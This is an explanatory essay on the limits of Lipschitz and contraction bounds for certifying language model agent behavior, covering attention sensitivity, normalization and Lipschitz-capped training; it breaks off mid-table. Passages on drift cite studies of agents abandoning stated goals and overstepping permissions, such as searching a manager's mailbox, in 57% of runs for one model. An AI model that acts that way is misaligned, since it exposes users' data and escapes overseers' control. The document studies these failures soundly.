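# How much Lipschitz and contraction bounds can say about language model agent behavior

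## What a sensitivity bound is and what it would have to prove

A sensitivity bound is a mathematical limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. The best-known kind is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor at Bonn who wanted to know when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, so Lipschitz required that a function's output change by at most a constant times the change in its input, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Machine learning researchers took up the condition because image classifiers can switch their answer after a change to the picture that is too small for a person to notice. If a classifier's Lipschitz constant is known and small, researchers can compute a size of change below which its answer cannot switch, and they have spent a decade building classifiers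 on that principle. It is a newer and harder question whether the same mathematics can guarantee anything about a language model agent, a program that lets a language model act through software tools for hundreds or thousands of steps.

### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes logits, one score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples the next token, drawing it at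 random with those probabilities. A temperature setting controls the randomness; at temperature zero, the model takes the token with the highest logit. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation.

An agent wraps a second loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this outer loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt and queries the model, which produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each call, and when it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. Everything the model reads at a given step is its context, and one complete run of the loop is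 a rollout. Bolin points out that the main output of a rollout is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than the final message.

### Lipschitz constants and contractions

Take a function f, a distance d₁ between its inputs and a distance d₂ between its outputs. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

d₂(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d₁(x, x′)

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Nothing in the definition requires the inputs to be vectors. Any two spaces will do, as long as each comes with a distance.

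This is the global constant. A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to inputs near a given point or within a stated region. For a differentiable function at a single input, it equals the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that give the rate at which each output changes with each input. If distance is measured in a straight line, this norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

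The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, shows why the distinction matters. Its slope peaks at ¼, at an input of zero, so its global constant is ¼, but near an input of 10 the slope is about 0.00005. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier literature gave the sigmoid's constant as 1. That figure is a correct upper bound but four times too large, and with neural networks a correct but oversized bound is usually the best anyone can get. Some functions, including the attention step of a standard transformer, have no global constant. The slope of x², for example, grows without limit, though between −1 and 1 it never exceeds 2.

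A contraction is a map with a Lipschitz constant below 1. What this buys becomes clear when the map runs many times over. Take the rule "multiply by a", start it from two numbers 0.01 apart, and apply it 100 times:

- With a = 1.1, the gap grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,781, to about 138.
- With a = 0.9, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027, to less than a millionth.

For a more complicated map, a constant of 1.1 allows such growth but doesn't guarantee it. The map might stretch differences in one direction and shrink them in all the others, and a given disturbance might never point in the direction that gets stretched. A constant of 0.9 guarantees that every disturbance shrinks at each step if no new errors are added. If each step multiplies the old gap by at most α < 1 and also adds an error of at most ε, the gap ends up no larger than ε/(1 − α), which is 10ε when α = 0.9.

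The formula is attractive for agents, and *AOI* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system that compresses its own memory, applies it. Its proof starts from "the assumed contraction-with-error property", and the rest follows in a few lines of algebra. That algebra doesn't help establish whether a real agent loop contracts, which is the hard part.

### The certified radius

A Lipschitz constant turns into a guarantee about a decision with the help of a margin, the gap between the score of the chosen option and that of its nearest rival. Suppose a model must choose between two options, "allow" and "refuse". Let F(x) be the logit for "allow" minus the logit for "refuse", so that the model allows whenever F is positive. At some input x the margin is F(x) = m. If L is the Lipschitz constant of F, then moving the input by δ lowers the score by at most L‖δ‖:

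F(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the decision. This distance is the certified radius. For example, logits of 4 and 1 give a margin of m = 3, so if L = 6, the radius is 0.5.

Papers often give L for the whole list of logits instead of for the difference between two of them. The radius then becomes m/(√2·L), here about 0.35, because the winner's logit can fall while the rival's rises. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and also estimated how far certified radii fall short in practice. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, their computed bound on L was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one gained only a further 13%, and the smallest change they could find that misled the classifier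 was 1.8 times the radius the local constant would have given. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the difficulty of computing L, and little came from reasoning about the worst case. In the worked example, a fortyfold overestimate of L would cut the radius from 0.5 to about 0.0125.

The formula has two limits. First, the constant applies to the scores and not to the decision, since an arbitrarily small step at the boundary between "allow" and "refuse" flips the outcome. Second, a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is right. Brau and colleagues observe that if a classifier is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood. If an agent's decision to delete the wrong folder is certified, for example, the agent will still delete it after any input change within that neighborhood.

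### The links a guarantee would have to cross

For an image classifier the story ends with the label. For an agent the label is one token among thousands, and each token can change what the model reads later. A guarantee about behavior has to survive this whole chain:

changed text → embeddings → layers → logits → chosen token → effect on the environment → next context

An agent freeing up disk space on a server might get a tool result that reads "last backup: passed" in one run and "last backup: failed" in another. The embeddings of the two words differ by a fixed amount, the layers carry that difference forward, and the logits shift. If the most likely token stays the same, the two runs agree for now. If it changes, one run may delete the old files while the other makes a copy first. The next directory listings then differ by many lines, and each run continues from its own listing.

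Lipschitz bounds apply most naturally to the middle of the chain, between embeddings and logits, where everything is a vector and most of the operations are smooth. They are harder to apply to the input text, which changes by whole tokens. A certified radius smaller than the distance to the nearest other embedding covers no other text. If a word is inserted, the two lists of embeddings have different lengths, and ordinary vector distance does not apply. The Levenshtein distance avoids this problem by counting the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It satisfies all the axioms of a distance. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a method for training text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under this distance, but those classifiers are convolutional networks, not transformers.

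The far end of the chain poses a different problem, because a file system or a bank account need not respond smoothly. Some effects are also permanent. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines an irreversible operation as one after which the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the information it then has. This matters for any argument from contraction, because a disturbance could in principle disappear completely from an agent's context while a file deleted because of it stays deleted.

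### Changed context and changed model

People who ask whether an agent is "stable" may have either of two disturbances in mind, and the mathematics treats them differently.

One is a changed context, where the same model f reads x in one run and a slightly different x′ in another. A Lipschitz constant limits the distance between f(x) and f(x′). An experiment by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gives an idea of how much can depend on context alone. In a simulated trading firm, they told agents to maximize profit and exposed them to messages that pushed toward cutting emissions. Over 30 steps, the newer models they tested, from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, barely strayed from the goal. When the same models instead took over after step 30 from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already strayed, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on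 in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the stated goal. The result does not estimate a Lipschitz constant, because 30 steps of another agent's mistakes are a large change in context, but it does show that a model that behaves well from a clean start may not do so when its context changes.

The other disturbance is a changed model. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, and fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. Both produce a new function g. A Lipschitz constant in the input doesn't bound the distance between g(x) and f(x) for the same x, so the guarantee needs a separate limit ε on that distance over all the contexts that matter. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure a gap of this form. They give a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation history and compute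 the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. Their test models are not slight variants of the reference, but the comparison would work the same way for a quantized copy.

In a running agent a changed model soon creates a changed context, because after the first differing token the two models no longer read the same text. The triangle inequality puts the two effects together:

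distance between f(x) and g(x′) ≤ ε + L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of g. A guarantee for a quantized agent therefore needs both numbers, while a guarantee for one fixed model needs only L.

### Which distance?

All of these formulas contain a distance, but there is no agreed way to measure distance between behaviors. "Delete the file" and "do not delete the file" differ by a few characters but are opposite instructions. Two scripts that share almost no lines can leave a computer in the same state. Distance between texts is therefore a poor measure of distance between actions, since it can be either too small or too large.

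Each group studying behavioral drift, the growing departure of an agent's actions from a stated reference, has built its own measure. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the trading simulation, compares each run under pressure with an undisturbed baseline run. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.2. A second score covers inaction, such as failing to sell holdings that no longer fit. Menon and colleagues replaced the cumulative score with one based on current holdings, so that an agent's score can return to zero. For a second simulation, in which the agent ranks patients in an emergency room, they counted the pairs of patients in the wrong order. The trading and emergency room scores both run from 0 to 1, but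 a drift of 0.2 in one is hardly comparable to a drift of 0.2 in the other.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent oversteps its permissions in the data it opens, the tools it uses, the scope of the task or how long it keeps going. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for extra material. On 648 tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the work in 92% of runs and overstepped in 57%. A distance computed only on the finished work would miss most of this overstepping. Any sensitivity bound would also miss the mailbox search if the agent did it under every wording of the request, because its behavior would not change with the wording.

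Choosing a reference is no easier than choosing a distance. Since a task usually has many acceptable solutions, El Hamraoui and colleagues compare a run with a set of faithful runs and say drift starts at the step after which the run can no longer match any of them. There is also no single undisturbed run to measure from, because repeated runs of the same prompt can differ. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs among repeated runs of a prompt reached 100% at temperature 0.7. A bound would therefore have to compare probability distributions over runs, not individual runs.

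*SAHOO* (2026), a paper on safeguards for self-improving systems, combines several distances into one drift score, a weighted average of semantic, lexical, structural and distributional differences. It includes a proposition that this score is Lipschitz, meaning that small changes in two responses change the score only a little. The proposition doesn't bound how strongly a model's responses react to its context, and someone still has to choose the weights.

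A careless choice of distance measures can make a Lipschitz bound vacuous, meaning that it holds for every agent and so rules nothing out. Suppose we measure the difference between contexts by Levenshtein distance and the difference between behaviors by any score from 0 to 1. Two different texts are at least 1 apart, and two behaviors are at most 1 apart, so every agent has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Even an agent that wipes the disk whenever it reads a comma satisfies this bound.

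A guarantee doesn't need a distance between behaviors if it names the behavior to exclude. It could be roughly that, for every context within k edits of a given one, the probability that the agent writes outside its own folder in the next 1,000 steps is below one in a million. This guarantee still needs a distance between inputs, and its proof would still have to cover every link of the chain for 1,000 consecutive steps.

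## How sensitive the attention layer is

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. If a tool result reads "failed" instead of "passed", the difference can reach an agent's next action only through attention. Attention is also the hardest step to bound. Most other operations multiply by a fixed matrix or apply a simple function to one number at a time, so their Lipschitz constants are easy to work out. Attention multiplies its inputs by each other, so its sensitivity depends on those inputs.

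### The attention formula

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors that enter an attention step, one for each of the n tokens in the context. The step uses three matrices, Q, K and V, whose entries the model learned in training. For position i, it computes a score for every token j:

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √k,

where k is the number of entries in Qxᵢ. The softmax function turns these n scores into weights Pᵢ₁, …, Pᵢₙ, which are positive and add up to 1. The output at position i is the weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by V:

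fᵢ = V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ).

The score depends on Q and K only through their product, so we can combine them into one matrix A = KᵀQ/√k and write the score as xⱼᵀAxᵢ. Models that generate text use masked attention, in which position i averages only over tokens 1 to i. A full attention layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

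### Why no global constant exists

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number and V = 1. The scores are then a·xᵢ·xⱼ for some fixed number a. Set xᵢ to zero. All the scores for position i become zero, whatever the other tokens are, so every weight is 1/n and the output is the plain mean of the tokens. Now move xᵢ slightly away from zero. The scores spread apart, tokens at one end of the range gain weight at the expense of those at the other, and the output moves at the rate

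∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = 1/n + a · Var(x₁, …, xₙ).

This variance is one entry of the Jacobian. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so neither the variance nor the Jacobian has an upper bound.

For example, if a = 1 and the three tokens are 0, 10 and −10, their variance is about 66.7, so the rate is about 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 then moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. If the other two tokens are 1,000 and −1,000, the rate rises to about 667,000. The same reasoning applies to vectors of any dimension, and Kim and colleagues show that adding constant terms to the queries and keys (Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ) does not bound the rate.

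Softmax on its own is not very sensitive. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its Lipschitz constant is exactly ½ in every p-norm, including straight-line distance. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had used ¼, which is too small. In straight-line distance, softmax is most sensitive when two tokens share almost all the weight equally. When Nair added small random disturbances to attention scores inside GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, the largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4999 and 0.4995, very close to the limit of ½.

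But attention takes tokens as input and applies softmax to scores computed from them. In the example with 10 and −10, moving the first token by 0.01 changes the other two scores by 0.1 each, because each score is a product with a token of size 10. Softmax turns those changes into weight changes of about 0.033, which the weighted average multiplies by tokens of size 10 again. Token size therefore affects both the scores and the average, so the sensitivity can grow with the square of token size.

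### A version of attention that has a constant

Kim and colleagues also proposed a fix called L2 attention, which replaces the dot product in the score with minus the squared distance between Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ and uses the same matrix for Q and K. A distant token then gets an exponentially small weight, which more than cancels its size. With the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the two distant ones get weights of around e⁻¹⁰⁰, and moving the first token by 0.01 moves the average by only about 0.01. With a shared matrix, every token is at distance zero from itself, so there is always at least one nearby token to receive weight. If Q and K differ, L2 attention has no global Lipschitz constant either.

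Even for this version, the upper bound on sensitivity grows with the context length n. It grows roughly like log n if we measure the largest change in any single entry, and like √n · log n if we measure straight-line distance.

The repair did little harm to performance in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which trained small transformers to predict text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention reached its best test loss, 1.017, at 8 layers and failed to train beyond 10. L2 attention reached 1.008 at 12 layers and still trained at 18, the most that fitted on one GPU. A stricter variant, which divided each attention step by its bound to make it a contraction, did more harm. Its loss at 2 layers was 1.246, against 1.061 for ordinary attention, and it needed 16 layers to reach 1.029.

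Even when attention is a contraction, the layer always gives different outputs for different inputs. A transformer adds the attention step's output f(x) to its input x, and if f is a contraction, the sum x + f(x) is invertible. Kim and colleagues wanted this invertibility for use in other kinds of model. For an agent, it would mean that the attention layer can shrink a disturbance but never remove it completely.

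Large production models mostly still use dot products, so the negative theorem applies to their attention step unless something keeps the inputs small.

### What normalization does

Normalization limits the size of the vectors that attention receives. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm skips the mean and the offset, and rescales the vector to a fixed length before applying the gains. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) points out that attention receives normalized vectors in both of the usual transformer designs. Whatever a vector's original size, normalization puts it on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains and offsets. With 768 entries per vector, gains of 1 and offsets of 0, no vector can be longer than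 √768 ≈ 27.7.

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, as does any function with continuous derivatives. Kim and colleagues had already mentioned restricting the inputs this way, and warned that knowing a constant is finite doesn't help much if it may be enormous.

Normalization also affects sensitivity. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) shows that LayerNorm stretches small differences around a vector x by at most the largest gain divided by σ(x), the standard deviation of the vector's entries. With gains of 1 and σ(x) = 10, differences shrink at least tenfold. When the entries are nearly equal, σ(x) is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations add a small number ε to the variance, which caps the stretch at the largest gain divided by √ε. With gains of 1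 and ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the cap is about 316.

Without ε, normalization's sensitivity to its input would have no upper limit, because two tiny vectors pointing in opposite directions would land on opposite sides of the ellipsoid however close together they started. Normalization therefore solves the problem of very large inputs but creates a milder one for very small inputs. A bound that covers both steps has to multiply the Lipschitz constants of attention and normalization.

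LayerNorm also removes some differences between vectors before they reach attention. Adding the same number to every entry of a vector doesn't change LayerNorm's output, and rescaling the whole vector barely changes it. In the more common design, though, the addition x + f(x) carries the unnormalized vector past attention, so the model keeps these differences.

### Growth with the length of the context

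How large is the finite constant? Castin and colleagues gave the first answer for masked attention, the kind that language models use to generate text. If no token vector is longer than R, one head satisfies

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. The distance here is the straight-line distance over the whole context, so the changes in all n vectors count together: square every changed entry, add up the squares and take the root.

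Suppose, as an illustration not based on any particular model, that ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 100 and the context has 100,000 tokens. The bound for a single head is then about 55,000. With 1,000 tokens it would be about 5,500, since the bound grows tenfold when the context grows a hundredfold. For a layer with several heads, the available bound is the sum of the heads' individual bounds, each multiplied by the norm of the matrix that combines that head's output with the others.

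The square root of n comes from a situation in which one token influences all the others. Castin and colleagues build it by pointing one vector in a carefully chosen direction and giving the remaining n − 1 vectors the same value, for instance the exact opposite. Each of the n − 1 positions then puts most of its weight on the odd one out. If that token moves by δ, then all n − 1 outputs move by a similar amount, and together they cover a straight-line distance of about √(n − 1) · δ. For unmasked attention with V equal to the identity matrix, this gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant:

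L ≥ √(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)),

where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. As long as n is no larger than 1 + e^(2γR²), the right-hand side is at least √(n − 1)/2. In the trained models they examined, γR² was on the order of 100 to 1,000, so this condition holds for any context that a computer could store. They did not prove the lower bound for masked attention, but a similar arrangement should work there if the odd token comes first, where every later position can use it.

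Castin and colleagues call their bound tight, but they mean its growth with n, not its size. In the illustrative example, the lower bound on the worst-case constant is only about 158, while their upper bound for unmasked attention is about 110,000. The true worst case could be anywhere in between. Sensitivity also varies greatly between inputs. If all n tokens are identical and V is the identity matrix, the local constant is exactly 1 at any length.

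There is a second bound that does not contain n at all. It comes from treating the context as a probability distribution over vectors, which makes sense even for infinitely long inputs, and it reads

L ≤ ‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²).

For ‖A‖R² = 100, this bound is about 10⁸⁹, which is tighter than the square-root bound only for contexts of more than about 10¹⁷⁴ tokens. For unmasked attention, Castin and colleagues found inputs whose sensitivity grows exponentially in R², so the bound can't be improved much. But those inputs require impractically long contexts, and the square-root bound is tighter at realistic lengths.

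### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Attention layers are much less sensitive on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues ran pieces of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles through two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. For each piece, they computed the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers, using a numerical method that finds the largest stretch without computing the full Jacobian. They tested BERT with and without masking, and GPT-2 with random weights and after training.

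On real text, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in BERT and in the randomly initialized GPT-2. At that rate, the layer is twice as sensitive on a text 16 times as long, compared with four times as sensitive in the worst case. When the researchers fed the layers artificial "one against the rest" vectors instead, growth rose to √n, as the theory predicts. For BERT, these vectors were about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, the vectors needed a length of 100, compared with about 28 on real text, because shorter ones gave slower growth. The researchers inserted the vectors directly into the layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether any actual text could produce them.

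In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, sensitivity could grow even faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so the typical size of its tokens changed with the length of the input, even after normalization, and R grew along with n.

If the n^(1/4) trend continued, going from 100 tokens to 100,000 would multiply the sensitivity by about 5.6. With √n growth, the factor would be about 32. But this is a long extrapolation from two old models, one of which already deviated from the trend.

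### Dependence on the attention weights

The bounds so far use the size of the matrices and tokens, but ignore how a head actually distributes its weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, put this information back in. At a given input, their bound on the local constant of one head is

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖).

Here P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of all token vectors, and Mᵢ is the Jacobian of softmax at position i. The first term covers the effect of changing the tokens while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second covers the effect of the resulting change in those weights.

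‖Mᵢ‖ is at most ½ and often far smaller. Yudin and colleagues prove that it is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights at that position. This bound is close to zero when one token has almost all the weight or when the weight is spread thinly over many tokens. On a large vision transformer, a model that treats patches of an image as tokens, the bound was on average within 3.5% of the true norm. The resulting bound for attention was tighter in every layer and head than all the earlier ones they compared it with.

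Those images had only 196 tokens, however, and the bound can behave badly on long contexts. The factor ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, and the maximum runs over all positions, so a single position that splits its weight evenly between two tokens is enough to set ‖Mᵢ‖ to ½ for the whole context. With the illustrative values from before and vectors of 768 entries, all of length R, the second term would then lie somewhere between 13,000 and 10 million, depending on how the tokens are arranged. If every position spread its weight evenly over the whole context, the total would be at most 201. (Yudin and colleagues also tightened the worst-case bound for unmasked attention, which drops from 110,000 to about 64,000 in the example.)

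They also used their formula in training, by penalizing attention weights that make softmax sensitive. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under a standard attack from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under a stronger attack, with a smaller limit on the change to each pixel, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, so the attack still fooled the classifier nearly every time.

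Emadi looks at the same softmax Jacobian with a different way of measuring distance. Suppose that each score may change by at most a small amount δ. How much probability can move between tokens? The worst strategy is to divide the tokens into two groups, raise all the scores in one group by δ and lower all those in the other. If the first group S holds a total weight of p(S), the absolute changes in the weights then add up to 4p(S)(1 − p(S)) · δ. The most damaging choice of S is the one closest to half the total weight, which leads to an exact formula:

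sensitivity = θ(p)/τ, with θ(p) = 4 · max over S of p(S)(1 − p(S)).

The temperature τ here is a number that divides the attention scores, normally 1, and has nothing to do with the temperature used to sample tokens. The factor θ is 1 if some group of tokens holds exactly half the weight, and 0 if one token holds everything. The two measures can disagree completely about the same weights:

| Attention weights | Norm of the softmax Jacobian, straight-line distance | θ |
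|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal over 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 1 |

The apparent contradiction in the last row comes only from a difference in what counts as a small disturbance. Changing each of 1,000 scores by δ is a change of size δ in Emadi's measure and about 32δ in straight-line distance. The effect on the weights is also spread over 1,000 tokens, so it looks small in straight-line distance and large if we add up the sizes of all the changes.

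Emadi tested whether attention becomes less sensitive as a model learns to focus on particular tokens, using three models with 774 million parameters early in training. The average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer and at every point sampled. Finding θ exactly is too slow for long texts, but any group of tokens gives a lower limit on it, and these limits were already close to 1. θ stayed high because it is always at least 1 − p₁², where p₁ is the largest weight, so a largest weight of 0.174 still leaves it at 0.97 or more. Only a minority of positions had a dominant token and a clearly lower θ. The runs covered only 2,000 training updates, and fully trained models may have more such positions.

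### Removing the length by changing the distance

The choice of distance also decides whether the bound for the whole attention step depends on n. Instead of adding up the changes in all the tokens, Emadi measures only the token that changes the most. With this distance, averaging can't amplify anything. If every vector in a weighted average moves by at most δ, then the average moves by at most δ, whether it covers ten vectors or 100,000. What remains is the change in the weights, and θ ≤ 1 limits that at any length. For one head, before the matrix that combines the heads, the result is

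L ≤ ‖V‖ · (1 + 2R²‖Q‖‖K‖/√k).

If R²‖Q‖‖K‖/√k is 100 and ‖V‖ is 1, the bound is 201 for every context length, compared with the earlier bound of 55,000 at 100,000 tokens. The bound is smaller because distance is measured differently, not because attention is safer. The 55,000 mostly reflected how many outputs could move at once. The two distances can differ by a factor of up to √n, and multiplying 201 by the square root of 100,000 gives about 64,000, which is close to the earlier bound.

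For an agent, the new distance is in some ways better. The model computes its next token from the final vector at the last position, so a bound on how far that one vector can move is more relevant than a bound on the combined movement of 100,000 vectors. On the input side the new distance is cruder, because it is the same whether one token changes by a given amount or all of them do. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100,000 tokens, and a change to one of them doesn't affect the weights, the average moves by only a hundred-thousandth of that change, but the bound doesn't account for this.

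The bound can also be large even though it doesn't depend on length. A layer the size of BERT's has 12 heads and vectors of 768 entries. If all its weight matrices have norm 1 and its normalization has gains of 1 and no offsets, Emadi's bound for the layer is 12 × (1 + 192) = 2,316.

Even the figure of 201 for a single head is useful only if no token moves by more than about 1% of R. Each output is an average of vectors no longer than R, multiplied by V, so with ‖V‖ = 1 two outputs at the same position can never be more than 2R apart. Once some token moves by more than about 1% of R, 201 times the input change is greater than 2R.

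## Why bounds grow so large over a whole transformer

An attention layer of BERT's size can have a bound of 2,316 even when all its weight matrices have norm 1, and BERT stacks 12 such layers. Two rules turn bounds on the parts of a network into a bound on the whole:

- In sequence, constants multiply. If f stretches differences by at most 3 and g by at most 5, then g(f(x)) stretches them by at most 15.
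- In parallel, constants add. With the same two functions, f(x) + g(x) stretches differences by at most 8.

The rules never give a number that is too small, but they can give one that is far too large.

### Residual connections

Both rules apply at every step of a transformer because each attention or feed-forward block f has a residual connection, which adds the block's input x to its output to give x + f(x). Passing x through unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if f has constant c, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + c, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives.

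A block with a constant of 1 therefore gives a bound of 2 once its input is added back, even though the block alone doesn't increase differences. If the block returns its input x unchanged, the sum is 2x, and differences do double. A model with 12 layers has 24 residual connections, one for each attention block and one for each feed-forward block, so the bound for the whole stack is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If each attention block has a constant of 2,316 instead of 1, the 12 attention steps alone give a bound of 2,317¹² ≈ 10⁴⁰.

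If the block instead returns −x, its constant is still 1 and the bound is still 2, but x + f(x) is zero for every input, so all differences vanish. The rule accounts for how strongly a block responds but not for the direction of its response.

### Averaging instead of adding

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, replace the sum with a weighted average. With N residual connections, each one computes

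((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x).

If f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the weighted average of the old vector and f's output, and so does a stack of any depth. However, the averaging reduces each block's influence. With N = 24, the output of a residual connection is 23/24 of the old vector plus 1/24 of the new one.

Averaging also keeps the bound small when blocks are slightly too sensitive. A block with constant c gives a factor of 1 + (c − 1)/N, and N such factors multiply to less than e^(c−1). For c = 2, the bound for the whole stack stays below 2.72 at any depth, whereas ordinary residual connections would give 3²⁴, about 280 billion, for 24 blocks. But the averaged bound grows quickly with c, reaching about 10¹⁷ for c = 100 and N = 24.

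So every block needs a constant close to 1. To achieve this for attention, Large and colleagues divide the scores by k, the number of entries in a query, instead of by √k. They also divide the output by 3, because the same input feeds the queries, keys and values, and three constants of 1 add up to 3. They prove that attention then has a constant of at most 1, provided that no query, key or value vector has a root mean square (RMS) above 1 and that the weight matrices have norms of at most 1. The RMS is the square root of the mean of a vector's squared entries, and it measures their typical size. The matrix norm is a version of the spectral norm that measures vectors by their RMS.

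Large and colleagues set up their networks to meet the conditions on the weights at the start of training but did not enforce them afterwards. They wanted to find learning rates that carry over from small models to large ones. An estimate of sensitivity is good enough for that, but a certificate requires the conditions to hold in the finished model.

### Capping the weights during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the averaged residual connections and the rescaled attention, removed all normalization layers, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training update.

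A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called singular values, and the largest of these is the spectral norm. The simplest way to limit it, spectral normalization, scales down the whole matrix, including directions whose singular values were not too large. Newhouse and colleagues wanted to shrink only the large singular values, but computing them all after every update is slow. Their "spectral soft cap" instead applies two cubic polynomials directly to the matrix, which changes all the singular values at once. The first turns a singular value s into s − αs³, and the second adds back α times the cube of the result. For small values the two corrections nearly cancel. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.499, while 2 becomes 1.37.

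The guarantee also requires a limit on how much one update can add. Muon, a recent training algorithm, has such a limit because the spectral norm of its updates never exceeds the learning rate. Newhouse and colleagues can therefore choose α just large enough to cancel the greatest possible growth. The more common AdamW has no such limit. In a comparison of 2,400 small training runs, Muon consistently reached better results than AdamW, with smaller Lipschitz bounds.

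Computing the bound for the network from the weight norms takes two passes. The first finds how large the vectors inside the network could become. Embeddings start with an RMS of at most 1. If the two matrices of a feed-forward block each have norm 16, the block can enlarge a vector by a factor of 16 × 16/1.1289 ≈ 227, where 1.1289 comes from a rescaling that keeps the slope of the block's activation function at or below 1. Taking a weighted average with the old vector reduces the factor to about 10.4. The second pass multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the blocks. A feed-forward block contributes the same 10.4, but the constant of an attention block grows with the square of the vector size from the first pass, because the network has no normalization to reset the vectors to a standard length.

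In a rough calculation for 12 layers where every weight norm is 16, the largest possible vector size grows about 47-fold per layer and ends near 10²⁰. The bound for the network is about 10²⁷⁴. The growth in possible vector size contributes a factor of 10²²¹ to this bound, while the attention weights contribute about 10⁴¹ and the feed-forward blocks only 10¹².

### What a small bound costs

The main experiment used transformers with 145 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on internet text. The baseline was a heavily tuned version of the same model, which predicted the next token correctly 39.4% of the time.

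| Model | Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Baseline in the style of Large and colleagues | none | none | 37.4% | 1,464 |
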